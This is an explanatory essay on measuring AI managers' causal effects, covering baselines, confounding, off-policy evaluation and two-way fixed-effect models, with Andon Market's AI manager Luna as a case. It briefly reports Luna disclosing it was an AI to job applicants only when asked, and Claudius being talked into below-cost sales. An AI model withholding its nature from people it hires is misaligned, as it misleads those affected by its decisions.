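# Evaluating AI systems as managers when results are late, noisy and shared

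## What would it mean to say that an AI system manages well?

A manager gets results through the work of others by dividing a goal into tasks, assigning them to workers, explaining what is wanted, checking the work, keeping people motivated, and deciding who joins and leaves the team. Companies and researchers now give parts of this job to AI systems, usually large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can also operate other software). Some of these systems direct people, and others direct AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. Judging whether an AI system manages well requires working out how its management affected the team's results. The results alone don't show this, because a team can succeed under a poor manager or fail under a good one.

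Much of the job needs only messages and a shared list of tasks. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a "manager agent" that breaks a goal into tasks, notes which must finish before others can start, assigns each to a human or AI worker, inspects the output, rewrites the plan when something fails, and reports to whoever set the goal. When the workers are AI agents, the manager may also set them up. In the benchmark *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a text-only model creates subagents, some of which can see images, and sets their permissions. In a few places, AI also handles hiring. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent recruiting a barista for a café posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed by telephone and made offers. Perrigo (2026) covered a dismissal in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

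Motivation applies less directly when the workers are AI agents. In a laboratory experiment with human teams, reported in *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) found that good managers' teams had their largest lead near the end of a task, when effort tends to flag. AI agents don't earn wages or tire. The nearest equivalent to motivating them is setting targets and wording instructions well, which is roughly what Anthropic tried when it gave the AI agent running its office shop an AI "CEO" with a tool for setting objectives.

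### The manager effect

Let Y(m) be the result a team would get over one period, such as a quarter, with manager m in charge. The result could be repairs finished, problems solved or profit. Let Y(m′) be the result the same team would get over the same period, from the same starting point, under some alternative m′. Statisticians call Y(m) and Y(m′) potential outcomes. The difference Y(m) − Y(m′) is the effect on that team's result, in that period, of having m instead of m′.

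Nobody can observe that difference, because the team had only one of the two managers. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, repeat Paul Holland's name for this, "the fundamental problem of causal inference". The missing result is a counterfactual, what would have happened under a different manager, and evidence about it has to come from other teams, other periods or a rerun. Researchers therefore aim at an average:

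manager effect = E[Y(m) − Y(m′)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the teams, tasks and chance outcomes that the claim covers. An AI system manages well, in this sense, if the effect is positive and big enough to matter when the system is compared with an alternative that somebody might really use. The effect depends on which two managers are compared and on the kind of team, so a system that manages eight coding agents very well may manage eight nurses badly.

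### The choice of comparison

Two experiments show how much depends on m′. Masters and colleagues put a manager built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in charge of 20 simulated workflows, five times each. They compared it with a manager that chose its type of action at random. They also tried a simple rule in which the same model read the plan once, assigned every task at the start and never intervened again.

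*AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on a stream of computing jobs sharing one machine. One of them, GLM-5.3, first decided for itself how much work to take on, and was then held to a fixed limit of either one or two jobs at a time. Medium workloads had ten jobs and heavy workloads had twenty.

| Result measured | AI manager | Alternative | Manager effect |
|---|---|---|---|
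| Goal completion, 0 to 1 (Masters and colleagues) | 0.313 | Random actions: 0.135 | +0.178 |
| | 0.313 | All tasks assigned at the start: 0.502 | −0.189 |
| Keeping to constraints, 0 to 1 | 0.589 | Random actions: 0.432 | +0.157 |
| | 0.589 | All tasks assigned at the start: 0.475 | +0.114 |
| Success on medium workloads (Zhu and colleagues) | 53.9% | One job at a time: 39.5% | +14.4 points |
| | 53.9% | Two jobs at a time: 56.6% | −2.7 points |
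| Success on heavy workloads | 44.4% | One job at a time: 28.6% | +15.8 points |
| | 44.4% | Two jobs at a time: 42.8% | +1.6 points |

The AI manager looks valuable in every row of the table when compared with a bad alternative, but most of that value disappears when it is compared with a decent fixed rule, and it does worse than the rule on goal completion. The GPT-5 manager kept to the constraints better than the rule did, so even the comparison with one alternative depends on which result is used. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run, and an evaluation that leaves them out probably overstates the manager's value.

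Another possible m′ is no manager at all. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gave 23 hard mathematics problems to agents built on the same model. Working independently, the agents solved 35%; a team of four solved 57%; an organisation that took the work through phases solved 78%. The phased organisation's gain is therefore 43 percentage points if it replaces independent agents and 21 if it replaces the team of four.

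An evaluation that compares an AI system with a human manager has to specify whether that human is the current manager, the person the firm could hire at the same cost, or the average manager in the industry. Weidmann and colleagues measure each manager against the average manager in their experiment. This is a sensible way to rank managers, but it cannot show whether having a manager helped, because every team had one.

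Effects measured against different alternatives can be added only if the teams, tasks and outcome are the same. In that case, if m beats m′ by 5 on average and m′ beats doing nothing by 3, then m beats doing nothing by 8.

### What counts as one manager

It is usually obvious when a different person has taken over as manager, but not when the software doing the job has changed. Lattimer and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, information and a working loop. Zhu and colleagues likewise report results for pairs of model and harness. The system being evaluated is best called a configuration, which consists of the model version and its instructions, memory, tools and permissions.

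This matters because Y(m) must have a definite meaning. Medical statisticians have the same concern about drugs and surgery, and they call the requirement consistency. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that without it, the analyst ends up comparing different treatments that share a label. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes the same problem as hidden "versions of treatment". If a supplier swaps the model in June, or somebody rewrites the instructions, a year's average for "the AI manager" may combine the results of two different managers and describe neither accurately.

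An AI system's memory changes every day it works, which makes it hard to decide when it has become a different manager. Under one workable convention, evaluators count the starting memory and the procedure for updating it as part of the configuration, and treat what the system then learns on the job as part of its performance, as they would with a person. The system remains the same manager as it learns, unless someone wipes its memory or loads another team's notes into it.

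Often an AI manager also has an overseer, a person who can correct, prompt or overrule it, and the team's result depends on both. Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and needed a reminder to look it up before it dismissed a worker, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Let Y(c, o) be the team's result with configuration c and overseer o. Then E[Y(c, o) − Y(c′, o)] compares two configurations under the same overseer, while E[Y(c, o) − Y(c, none)] is the overseer's expected effect on the result with configuration c, which may be zero or negative. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI stand-ins for particular managers, feared wasted meetings and abrupt reversals when the human leader later overturns the agent's decisions.

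### Four difficulties in one team

Suppose a company repairs lifts from twenty depots, and in January it puts an AI manager in charge of one of them, Northgate, which has eight technicians. The depot averaged 200 repairs a month in the six months before the change and 212 in the six months after. Did the AI manager cause the increase of twelve repairs a month?

The rise at Northgate may not reflect management at all, because the number of repairs varies from month to month anyway. Suppose the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single month from the average, is 20. If the months are independent of one another, the difference between two six-month averages has a standard deviation of 20 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 11.5. A rise of twelve or more would then occur about one time in seven even if management had not changed.

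Real manager effects may well be smaller than that. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that a manager one standard deviation better than average raises team performance by about 0.23 standard deviations. Given Northgate's monthly variation, that is fewer than five repairs a month. Detecting it at two standard deviations from chance would take more than twelve years of records both before and after the change. AI workers are not necessarily steadier. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, one system finished 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three repeats of the same thirty-task workload.

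Some effects of a manager's decisions also appear only after the comparison ends. Suppose the AI manager made time for its twelve repairs by postponing routine inspections. The spring figures would look good, but the neglected lifts would start failing in the winter. Hiring and training do the opposite, since they reduce the number of repairs now and bring benefits later. A six-month comparison would favour the wrong manager in both cases.

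The team also produces its results jointly. Suppose a senior technician at Northgate worked out how to diagnose door faults by telephone, and the AI manager taught the method to the other seven. Most of the gain depended on both of them, because the manager needed a method to teach and the technician would otherwise have been the only one using it. If each is credited with what would be lost in their absence, the credits add up to nearly twice the actual gain. This double counting doesn't affect the manager effect, which is only the difference another manager would make with the same technicians, but the manager effect doesn't determine how to divide a bonus.

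Finally, head office chose Northgate because it had the tidy digital records the software needed, and depots with tidy records tend to be well run. How well a depot was already run therefore influences both who manages it and how many lifts it repairs. This is confounding, and it undermines a comparison between Northgate and the other nineteen depots. Such a comparison needs the two groups to have the same potential outcomes on average, a condition that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls exchangeability. Random assignment aims to meet this condition, but head office did not choose the depot at random.

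More data would remove the noise but not the confounding. With a century of records, the company could measure the gap between Northgate and the other depots to the nearest repair and still not know how much of it came from the manager. Identification is the separate problem of working out which assumptions are needed for any amount of data to reveal the manager's effect. Cinelli and colleagues stress that such assumptions are inherently untestable and have to rest on knowledge of the subject, in this case knowledge of how head office actually chooses its depots.

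One common remedy is to compare each depot with itself. The analyst writes

repairs in depot d in month t = a(d) + τ × M(d, t) + noise

where M(d, t) is 1 in months when the AI manages the depot and 0 otherwise, and τ is the effect sought. The constant a(d), a separate one for each depot, is a fixed effect. It absorbs whatever is lastingly different about Northgate, such as newer lifts, better roads or those tidy records, without anyone having to measure it. Analysts can give managers their own constants too, alongside those of the teams. But a fixed effect absorbs only what stays fixed. If Northgate got new vans in the same January, τ includes the vans. Anthropic's AI "CEO" raises the same doubt: after its arrival the shop's discounts fell by about 80% and its giveaways by half, The Decoder reported, but Anthropic had also given the shopkeeping agent new tools.

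When a team consists only of AI agents, evaluators can compare managers more fairly than they could at a lift depot. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents can be rolled back, replayed and forked, so two managers can be given the same team in the same saved state, and neither starts with a better one. Chance still affects the results, as the run of 30, 6 and 30 shows, and a short rerun can't measure consequences that take a year to appear.

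### Choosing, improving and authorising

People ask how well an AI system manages for different reasons, and evidence that serves one of them can be nearly useless for another.

A firm choosing between systems needs to know the manager effect on its own kind of work, relative to what it would otherwise use and after running costs. Scores on tasks solved one at a time are a poor substitute. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 solved 74.9% and 74.3% of the medium-workload tasks when they took them individually, but delivered 53.9% and 68.1% when the tasks arrived as a stream to organise. *ClawArena-Team* gives every managing model the same pool of subagents, so differences in score depend more on how well the model manages.

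Developers trying to improve a system need to know where it goes wrong, and they can't learn that from a single overall score. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses a language model as judge to score an AI manager separately on breaking up the task, delegating the pieces and combining the results. *DecisionBench* (2026) supports scoring the process separately. When it varied what the managing agent knew about its fellow agents, the quality of the finished work hardly changed, and it concluded that evaluating quality alone would miss the differences in delegation. But a judge can reward delegation that merely looks orderly, so a process score is worth having only if raising it eventually improves results or lowers costs.

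Deciding how much authority to give a system requires a different measure, an upper bound on its rate of serious errors, because a good average can hide a rare disaster. If a system has made n independent decisions without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/n. Three hundred clean decisions are therefore still compatible with one serious error in a hundred. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* most wanted to hand over invoices, expense claims, leave requests and timesheets. These chores reach a large n quickly, and mistakes in them are easy to reverse. Dismissals are few, and each wrong one does a lot of damage. The record must also come from conditions like those the system will work under, because decisions that an overseer checked are weak evidence of what the configuration would do unchecked.

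### Results for the owner and treatment of the workers

This leaves open what Y is. Owners tend to care about output, cost and profit, while workers care about pay, hours, fair treatment and being listened to. A manager can improve one set of results while worsening the other. If Northgate's twelve extra repairs came from a harsher on-call rota, the AI manager helped the company at the technicians' expense. Combining both sets of results into a single weighted score would only hide the disagreement in the choice of weights.

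The early evidence on how AI managers treat workers is thin but not reassuring. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that AI assignments were presumed correct, so workers complied by default and were worse off if they deviated. One missed the contact with managers and fellow workers that the system had replaced. Masters and colleagues add that a worker may take the blame for a failure of the whole system, that the dull tasks may keep going to the same people, and that close monitoring exposes private communications. Interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often, or whether they happen more than under the manager the software replaced. The choice of m′ matters as much for workers as for owners. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* also expected an AI manager to be less affected by fatigue and personal preference than their human managers, but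 that too has not yet been measured.

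## What can be learned from the record of a single AI manager?

The fullest public record of an AI system managing people probably comes from Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a company that mainly tests AI models for safety before their developers release them, signed a three-year lease on the premises. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. By mid-August, more than a third of the money was gone, and Luna had recommended dismissing one of the people it had hired. This record is far from enough to show that Luna manages badly, and most of the reasons would apply to any AI manager with one team and one history.

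### What happened at Andon Market

The Next Web reported that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Sometimes it told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a worker recalls finding out only towards the end of her interview. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

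Luna made scheduling mistakes almost immediately. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. It also booked a technician and an Andon Labs employee for an early Sunday morning when the employee was not due to work, according to Moneywise. Later in April, it decided not to staff the shop as planned over a busy weekend, then reversed the decision after talking to the team, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna's buying was also erratic. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on sale.

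Luna wrote a handbook six days before it hired anyone. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. The dismissed worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, adds that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

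Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna found the rules and suggested a verbal warning. A researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna went back over the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

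Published accounts conflict on who had been dealing with the lateness until then. The Next Web reports that Luna spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. TechFeed, citing an earlier Andon Labs post, reports that Luna and the company's other AI manager gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) mentions a human manager who had talked to the worker offline, which might reconcile the two versions. If so, a person did some of the managing that reporters credited to Luna.

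### What the balance measures

According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and weak business sense. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further and treats the loss as a direct result of Luna's decisions.

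Leniency about lateness can't explain much of the $38,800 fall. Even if all 17 delays had lasted 68 minutes, like the one when the worker was alone, the shop would have gone without that worker for about 19 hours. Each of those hours would have had to cost about $2,000 to account for the fall, which is a lot for a shop that sells candles and books. Luna's spending decisions could have cost more, but judging them requires an estimate of what another manager would have spent on the same shop, and nobody has one.

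A new shop loses money at first under almost any manager. It pays for fittings, a mural and a full set of stock before it has regular customers, and its cash balance leaves out the value of unsold stock. Luna had already spent about $13,000 by the end of April, Sources reported. The balance also depends on which bills came out of the $100,000. Two full-time workers at an assumed wage of $25 an hour would cost about $39,000 between the opening and mid-August, which would account for the entire fall in the balance before any rent. Either the shop's sales covered a good deal of its costs, or Andon Labs paid some costs from elsewhere, and Luna's record looks much better in the first case.

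Publicity has the opposite effect. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from 13 days after the opening, concedes that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) called the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs and admitted that his own article was helping. A human manager would not have attracted those customers, so in a narrow sense they are part of the effect of having Luna in charge. But they came for the novelty, which will be gone by the time there are a hundred AI-run gift shops.

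Andon Labs made some of the important choices itself. Customers have to telephone Luna to pay, which isn't technically necessary, because the company wants them to experience buying from an AI. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the worker in the shop to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. Luna is partly to blame for the emails, but with an ordinary till, the sale would have taken a minute.

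Overseers also intervened, prompting the dismissal and helping when tools broke. Luna wrote in its post that it owns the outcomes and that if the shop fails, the failure is its alone. A language model's description of its own responsibility is not evidence of what caused those outcomes. The balance reflects both Luna and its overseers, and there is no period without the overseers for comparison.

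The record may not reflect a single manager. The Next Web named the model behind Luna as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star named Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the shop's iPad displayed "Claude Fable 5.2". Some of these differences may be reporting errors, but Luna's configuration had changed by December at the latest, even though the screen still showed the name Luna.

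Even if Andon Labs could correct for all of these things, it would still have only one shop. Northgate's monthly figures gave some idea of how much repairs vary by chance, but one final balance doesn't show how widely balances would vary if the same manager opened the same shop again. Andon Labs's benchmark VendingBench puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business and runs it hundreds of times because any one run could be misleading.

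Andon Labs' other ventures provide more cases but no comparisons. At its café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objected mainly to the burden on outsiders. Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes, and gave the police a sketch of a street it had never seen. The café's accounts don't include the time this wasted, so a balance can overstate a manager's performance as well as understate it.

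In the first phase of Project Vend, the office shop already mentioned, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius lost money, and Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But by then Claudius had a newer model, customer records, inventory tools and payment links, and the project had expanded to three cities. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

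A single record is more useful for showing that something can happen, and how. Luna's log is a counterexample to any claim that an AI manager will reliably enforce a policy it wrote itself. It also suggests that the problem was memory more than reluctance, since Luna went weeks without reaching a decision but reached one once its overseers gave it the rules and the history together. However, the overseers also asked whether the worker was the right fit, a fairly strong hint that may have prompted the decision.

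### Replaying the decision

If results are this hard to interpret, evaluators might judge the decisions instead. Andon Labs did something similar when it saved the situation Luna had faced, gave it to seven models three times each, and recorded what each recommended. Every run started from the same situation, so differences in the answers come from the models and from chance.

TechFeed reports that four of the seven models recommended dismissal all three times, and that more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. After a reader guessed that the older GPT-4o would keep the worker on, Andon Labs tested it, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

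With only three runs per model, the test is reasonable evidence that models differ but weak evidence about any one of them. A model that recommends dismissal with probability p will do so in all three runs with probability p³, which is still 5% when p is 37%. Three out of three is therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and none out of three with a rate as high as 63%.

In the hiring replay, all 21 runs recommended the same replacement worker Luna had, even though the application gave several causes for concern. Frequent job changes counted in the candidate's favour, as broad experience. After Andon Labs described the dismissed worker's behaviour again, 18 of the 21 runs wanted to check references before hiring. Luna failed to reach any of the referees, gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway, and again recommended hiring, as did 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs finally insisted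 on at least one reference, none came, and the candidate didn't get the job.

Luna's leniency in hiring was not a quirk of its model, so replacing the model probably wouldn't have fixed it. One reminder from an overseer changed more answers than switching between any of the seven models did, so the replay partly tests the overseer's wording. The replay can't show who was right, because nobody knows how the rejected candidate would have worked out, and models trained on much the same text may well share a mistake.

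A replay also starts too late, because by the time the seven models saw the dismissal case, somebody had noticed the problem and asked for a decision. Luna's main failing was that it did neither for weeks. Suppose two managers each oversee this worker for 30 days. The first recommends dismissal in 95% of replays but has a 1% chance each day of checking its records unprompted. The second recommends dismissal in 60% of replays but reviews attendance every week. A replay would rank the first higher, but if each review is independent of the last, the first has about a 25% chance of acting within the 30 days, while the second, with four reviews, has about a 97% chance.

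The replayed model also doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its answer. It doesn't have to cover the empty shifts, find a replacement or keep the support of the remaining staff, and the replay doesn't show whether the two-week improvement plan would have worked. The model also starts from a situation that Luna created. Another manager might have warned this worker in the first two weeks, or never have made the offer. Finding out what a different manager would have done from the start requires a paired run or a trial, and a shop can't be restarted from April.

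### Estimating a new manager from an old manager's log

Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method that uses an old manager's log to estimate how well a new manager would do. Replays show what the new manager would choose but not the results, and the log contains only the results of the old manager's choices. The method combines the two by giving more weight to logged decisions that the new manager would have been more likely to make than the old one was.

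Each entry in the log needs a situation x, an action a, and a reward r, which is a number for how well things went afterwards. Let π_old(a|x) be the probability that the old manager takes action a in situation x, and π_new(a|x) the same probability for the new one. With n logged decisions, the estimate is

value of new manager = (1/n) × Σ r × π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)

The ratio corrects for how often each action appears in the log. If the new manager would take an action four times as often as the old one did, each example of it counts four times.

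Suppose an old manager responded to 100 late arrivals at random, giving a formal warning 20% of the time and taking no action otherwise. The reward is 1 if the worker is on time for the next shift and 0 if not. The new manager would give a warning 80% of the time.

| Response | Times in the log | On time for next shift | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | 20 | 14 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 56 |
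| No action | 80 | 32 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 8 |

The old manager's average reward was 46/100, or 0.46. The estimate for the new manager is (56 + 8)/100, or 0.64, although it has never managed anyone. This estimate is less precise than the 100 decisions would suggest, because most of it rests on the 20 warnings. By a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 100 decisions are equivalent to only about 31.

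The calculation is simple, but it relies on three assumptions, and Luna's log would strain all of them.

The method needs the probability with which the old manager chose each action. Human managers can't supply these probabilities. A language model produces probabilities for fragments of text, not for actions such as "issue a warning", which it could word in thousands of ways after a long chain of reasoning. The practical substitute is to replay each saved situation many times and count how often the model chooses each action. Three runs are too few, because they can only give estimates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the method divides by the estimate. Replaying also requires that the old model still be available.

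The method also requires overlap, meaning that the old manager must sometimes have done whatever the new one would do. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received, so their log holds no information about what happens when a manager refuses. The formula still gives an estimate, with no error message, but it adds nothing for refusals, which amounts to assuming that each would have earned a reward of zero. Rare actions cause a milder problem. If the old manager warned workers once in a hundred times and the new one always would, each warning gets a weight of 100, and two or three lucky outcomes can decide the result.

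Finally, the estimate is reliable only if nothing outside the recorded situation influenced both the decision and the reward. At Andon Market, outside information did influence the decision, since Luna moved from a warning to dismissal after a person described offline conversations. Suppose a previous manager heard privately which workers had stopped caring, and warned only those. Those workers would have been late again more often than the others with or without a warning, and this confounding would make warnings look useless. Evaluators of AI managers have an advantage because they can save everything that entered the model's context, but they need to include the overseer's messages.

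### Why long sequences defeat the method

The example treated each late arrival as separate, but in management a warning today changes who turns up tomorrow. To evaluate a whole run of decisions, the analyst has to multiply their ratios together, and the product soon becomes useless.

Suppose the new manager would always make one definite choice, and the old manager makes the same choice 90% of the time, independently at each decision. A logged sequence is usable only if the two make the same choice at every decision, because a single mismatch makes the product zero.

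| Decisions in the sequence | Sequences that match throughout | Weight on each match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 12% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 38,000 |

If two managers agree on nine decisions in ten, a company would need about 38,000 logs of 100 decisions each to expect a single match over the whole sequence, and its estimate would then depend on that one log. Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day. At thirty a day, it would pass 100 decisions on its fourth day of trading and 4,000 by the middle of August. The chance of a match over 4,000 decisions is about 1 in 10^183, so one manager's log of a whole season can't be used in this way to evaluate the other, even though they agree so often.

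Statisticians can partly reduce this problem. They can weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, which helps with early rewards but not late ones. They can cut the log into short stretches and assume that each starts afresh, which ignores the slow consequences that make managers hard to judge. Or they can build a model that predicts the reward for any action, apply it to the new manager's choices, and use the weighted log only to correct the model's errors. For single decisions, this "doubly robust" estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities used in the weights are right. Over long sequences, the corrections become as erratic as before, and an analyst who drops them must rely on the predictions alone.

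Off-policy evaluation therefore suits small, frequent decisions with quick results, such as which worker gets the next repair or how to word a reminder. It is close to useless for judging whether a different system would have made Andon Market profitable.

### Asking people to rate the decisions

The remaining option is to ask people whether the decisions were good. Petersson said that a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. One staff member said in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews quotes workers who called reporting to an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting".

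These ratings measure different things. A manager who never objects to lateness is pleasant for workers who are often late, so an easy job is poor evidence of good management. The worker who found the job easy seemed to know this, and was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. The disgust may be a response to something Luna did or only to the label "AI", and an evaluator would have to vary the label to find out. Still, workers see things that never reach the log, such as who had left the shop floor, which Luna often didn't know.

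Outside experts have less at stake, but they see only what the evaluator shows them. A fair procedure gives them the information the manager had at the time, hides whether a person or an AI made the decision, and mixes in decisions by human managers for comparison. At least two experts should rate each case independently, and their agreement should be compared with what chance would produce. Most management decisions are routine, so experts will probably approve most of them. If two experts each approve 90%, they will agree 82% of the time even if they rate at random (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 85% would then be only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

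The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of raters. An evaluator who samples from Luna's decisions will miss the eleven late arrivals that have no recorded decision. It is better to start from events, such as every late arrival, complaint or missed delivery, and ask what the manager should have done about each.

Raters also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. A result carries some information. Suppose a rater thinks a decision is equally likely to have been sound or unsound, and that sound decisions of this kind work out 80% of the time and unsound ones 50%. A good result should raise the probability that the decision was sound from 50% to 62%, and a bad one should lower it to 29%. Raters who know the result often change their estimates by much more than that. And if they already know everything the manager knew, the result should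 hardly change their judgment, because the manager couldn't have known it when deciding.

The coverage of Luna is full of this hindsight. Readers first learn that the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which makes Luna's earlier patience look foolish, but Luna didn't know the final count in the first week. Luna should be judged by the standard it wrote down before hiring anybody, which required a written warning at the third late arrival. If the lateness was spread evenly and none of it was excused, that warning was due on about the fourth shift. By that standard Luna managed badly, even if the worker had been on time for every later shift.

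Hiding the results from raters removes outcome bias, but the raters still rely on their existing beliefs about good management. Suppose every expert on a panel thinks that early written warnings improve attendance, but in shops like this one the warnings drive people to quit. The panel will agree closely and prefer the wrong manager. Only results can correct such a belief, and they have to come from many more managers and teams than one shop can provide.

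## How is one manager's effect estimated from records of who managed whom?

Large employers such as retail chains, government agencies and service companies move managers between teams for their own reasons, and their personnel files show who ran which team in which month. Economists combine these files with output figures to estimate how much of a team's result came from its manager and how much the team would have produced under any manager. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced the method in 1999 for wages, which they divided into a part that follows the worker from job to job and a part that stays with the firm. Later researchers applied it to managers and teams instead of workers and firms.

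### Building the model

Take two teams over three quarters. Team 1 is weak and team 2 is strong, and their managers, A and B, swap teams before the third quarter.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 80 (A) | 80 (A) | 86 (B) |
| Team 2 | 120 (B) | 120 (B) | 114 (A) |

The simplest comparison averages each manager's results. A averages 91.3 and B averages 108.7, which puts B ahead by 17.3. But B ran team 2, the stronger team, for two of the three quarters, and A ran it for only one. Comparing the managers within each team removes that advantage. Team 1's results rose by 6 when B took over, and team 2's fell by 6 when B left, so B's effect is 6 higher than A's. The other 11.3 comes from the teams. Under the same manager, team 2 produces 34 more than team 1, and B ran team 2 for one more quarter out of three than A did, which adds a third of 34 to B's lead.

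To do this for hundreds of teams, the analyst writes every result as a sum:

y_jt = manager effect + team effect + period effect + error

Here y_jt is the result of team j in period t. The manager effect is a constant for the person who ran the team in that period, and it stays the same whichever team they run. Each team also has its own constant, the team effect, like each depot in the Northgate model. The period effect captures anything that affected all teams at once, such as a busy December, and the error is what remains. Economists call this a "two-way" model because managers and teams both have constants.

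Only the differences between managers' constants are meaningful, because adding 10 to every manager's constant and subtracting 10 from every team's would leave all the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to pick a baseline. If A's constant is set to zero, B's is 6, team 1's is 80 and team 2's is 114. These numbers reproduce all six results exactly because the example has no noise.

The period effects are zero in this example, but they matter if the third quarter was unusual. Suppose it added 4 to both teams' output, so that they produced 90 and 118. Team 1 now seems to have gained 10 from getting B, while team 2 seems to have lost only 2. If B's advantage is d and the quarter's effect is p, then d + p = 10 and p − d = −2. The only solution is d = 6 and p = 4.

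No set of constants fits real data exactly, so the analyst chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared errors. A computer can find it by repeated averaging. It starts with the team averages, 82 and 118, subtracts them from the results, and averages what is left for each manager, which puts B ahead by 5.3. It then subtracts these manager effects from the original results, recalculates the team averages, and repeats the process. B's lead is 5.9 after the second round and 5.99 after the third. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023) used an algorithm of this general kind to estimate constants for 3,584 managers and 2,773 stores.

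Most studies use the logarithm of the result, which assumes that a manager adds a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Suppose one manager adds 10% and another adds nothing, and their teams would otherwise produce 100 and 50. The total is 160 if the better manager has the larger team and 155 if they have the smaller one. If the better manager instead added 10 to either team, the total would be 160 both ways. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, estimated that Italy's social security agency would produce at least 6.9% more if its better managers ran its largest and most productive offices. That estimate depends partly on whether managers' effects are percentages. Metcalfe and colleagues tested this assumption in the stores they studied and found that good managers added more in good stores.

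### Why some managers have to move

Suppose A had always managed team 1, which always produced 80, and B had always managed team 2, which always produced 120. The gap of 40 could come entirely from the managers, entirely from the teams, or from any mixture of the two. A longer record of the same pairings would not separate their effects. Statistical software may still report an estimate because it drops one of the overlapping constants, but the estimate depends on which one it drops.

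A replacement within a single team gives partial information. If B takes over from A at team 1 and neither ever works elsewhere, the change in the team's results is an estimate of B's advantage, but it also includes the effect of any other change, such as Northgate's new vans. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) considered this inadequate for *Managing with Style*, their study of top executives. They estimated a constant only for executives they could observe in at least two firms, so that an executive's influence had to appear in more than one firm to count.

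Movers, the managers seen with more than one team, also allow comparisons between managers who never managed the same team. Suppose B, who is 6 better than A, later moves to team 3, and team 3 does 4 better under its next manager, C. Then C is 10 better than A, although no team has had both of them. Each comparison in the chain adds error, so long chains can become too noisy to use. If the two comparisons here are independent and each has a standard error of 3, the comparison of C with A has a standard error of about 4.2.

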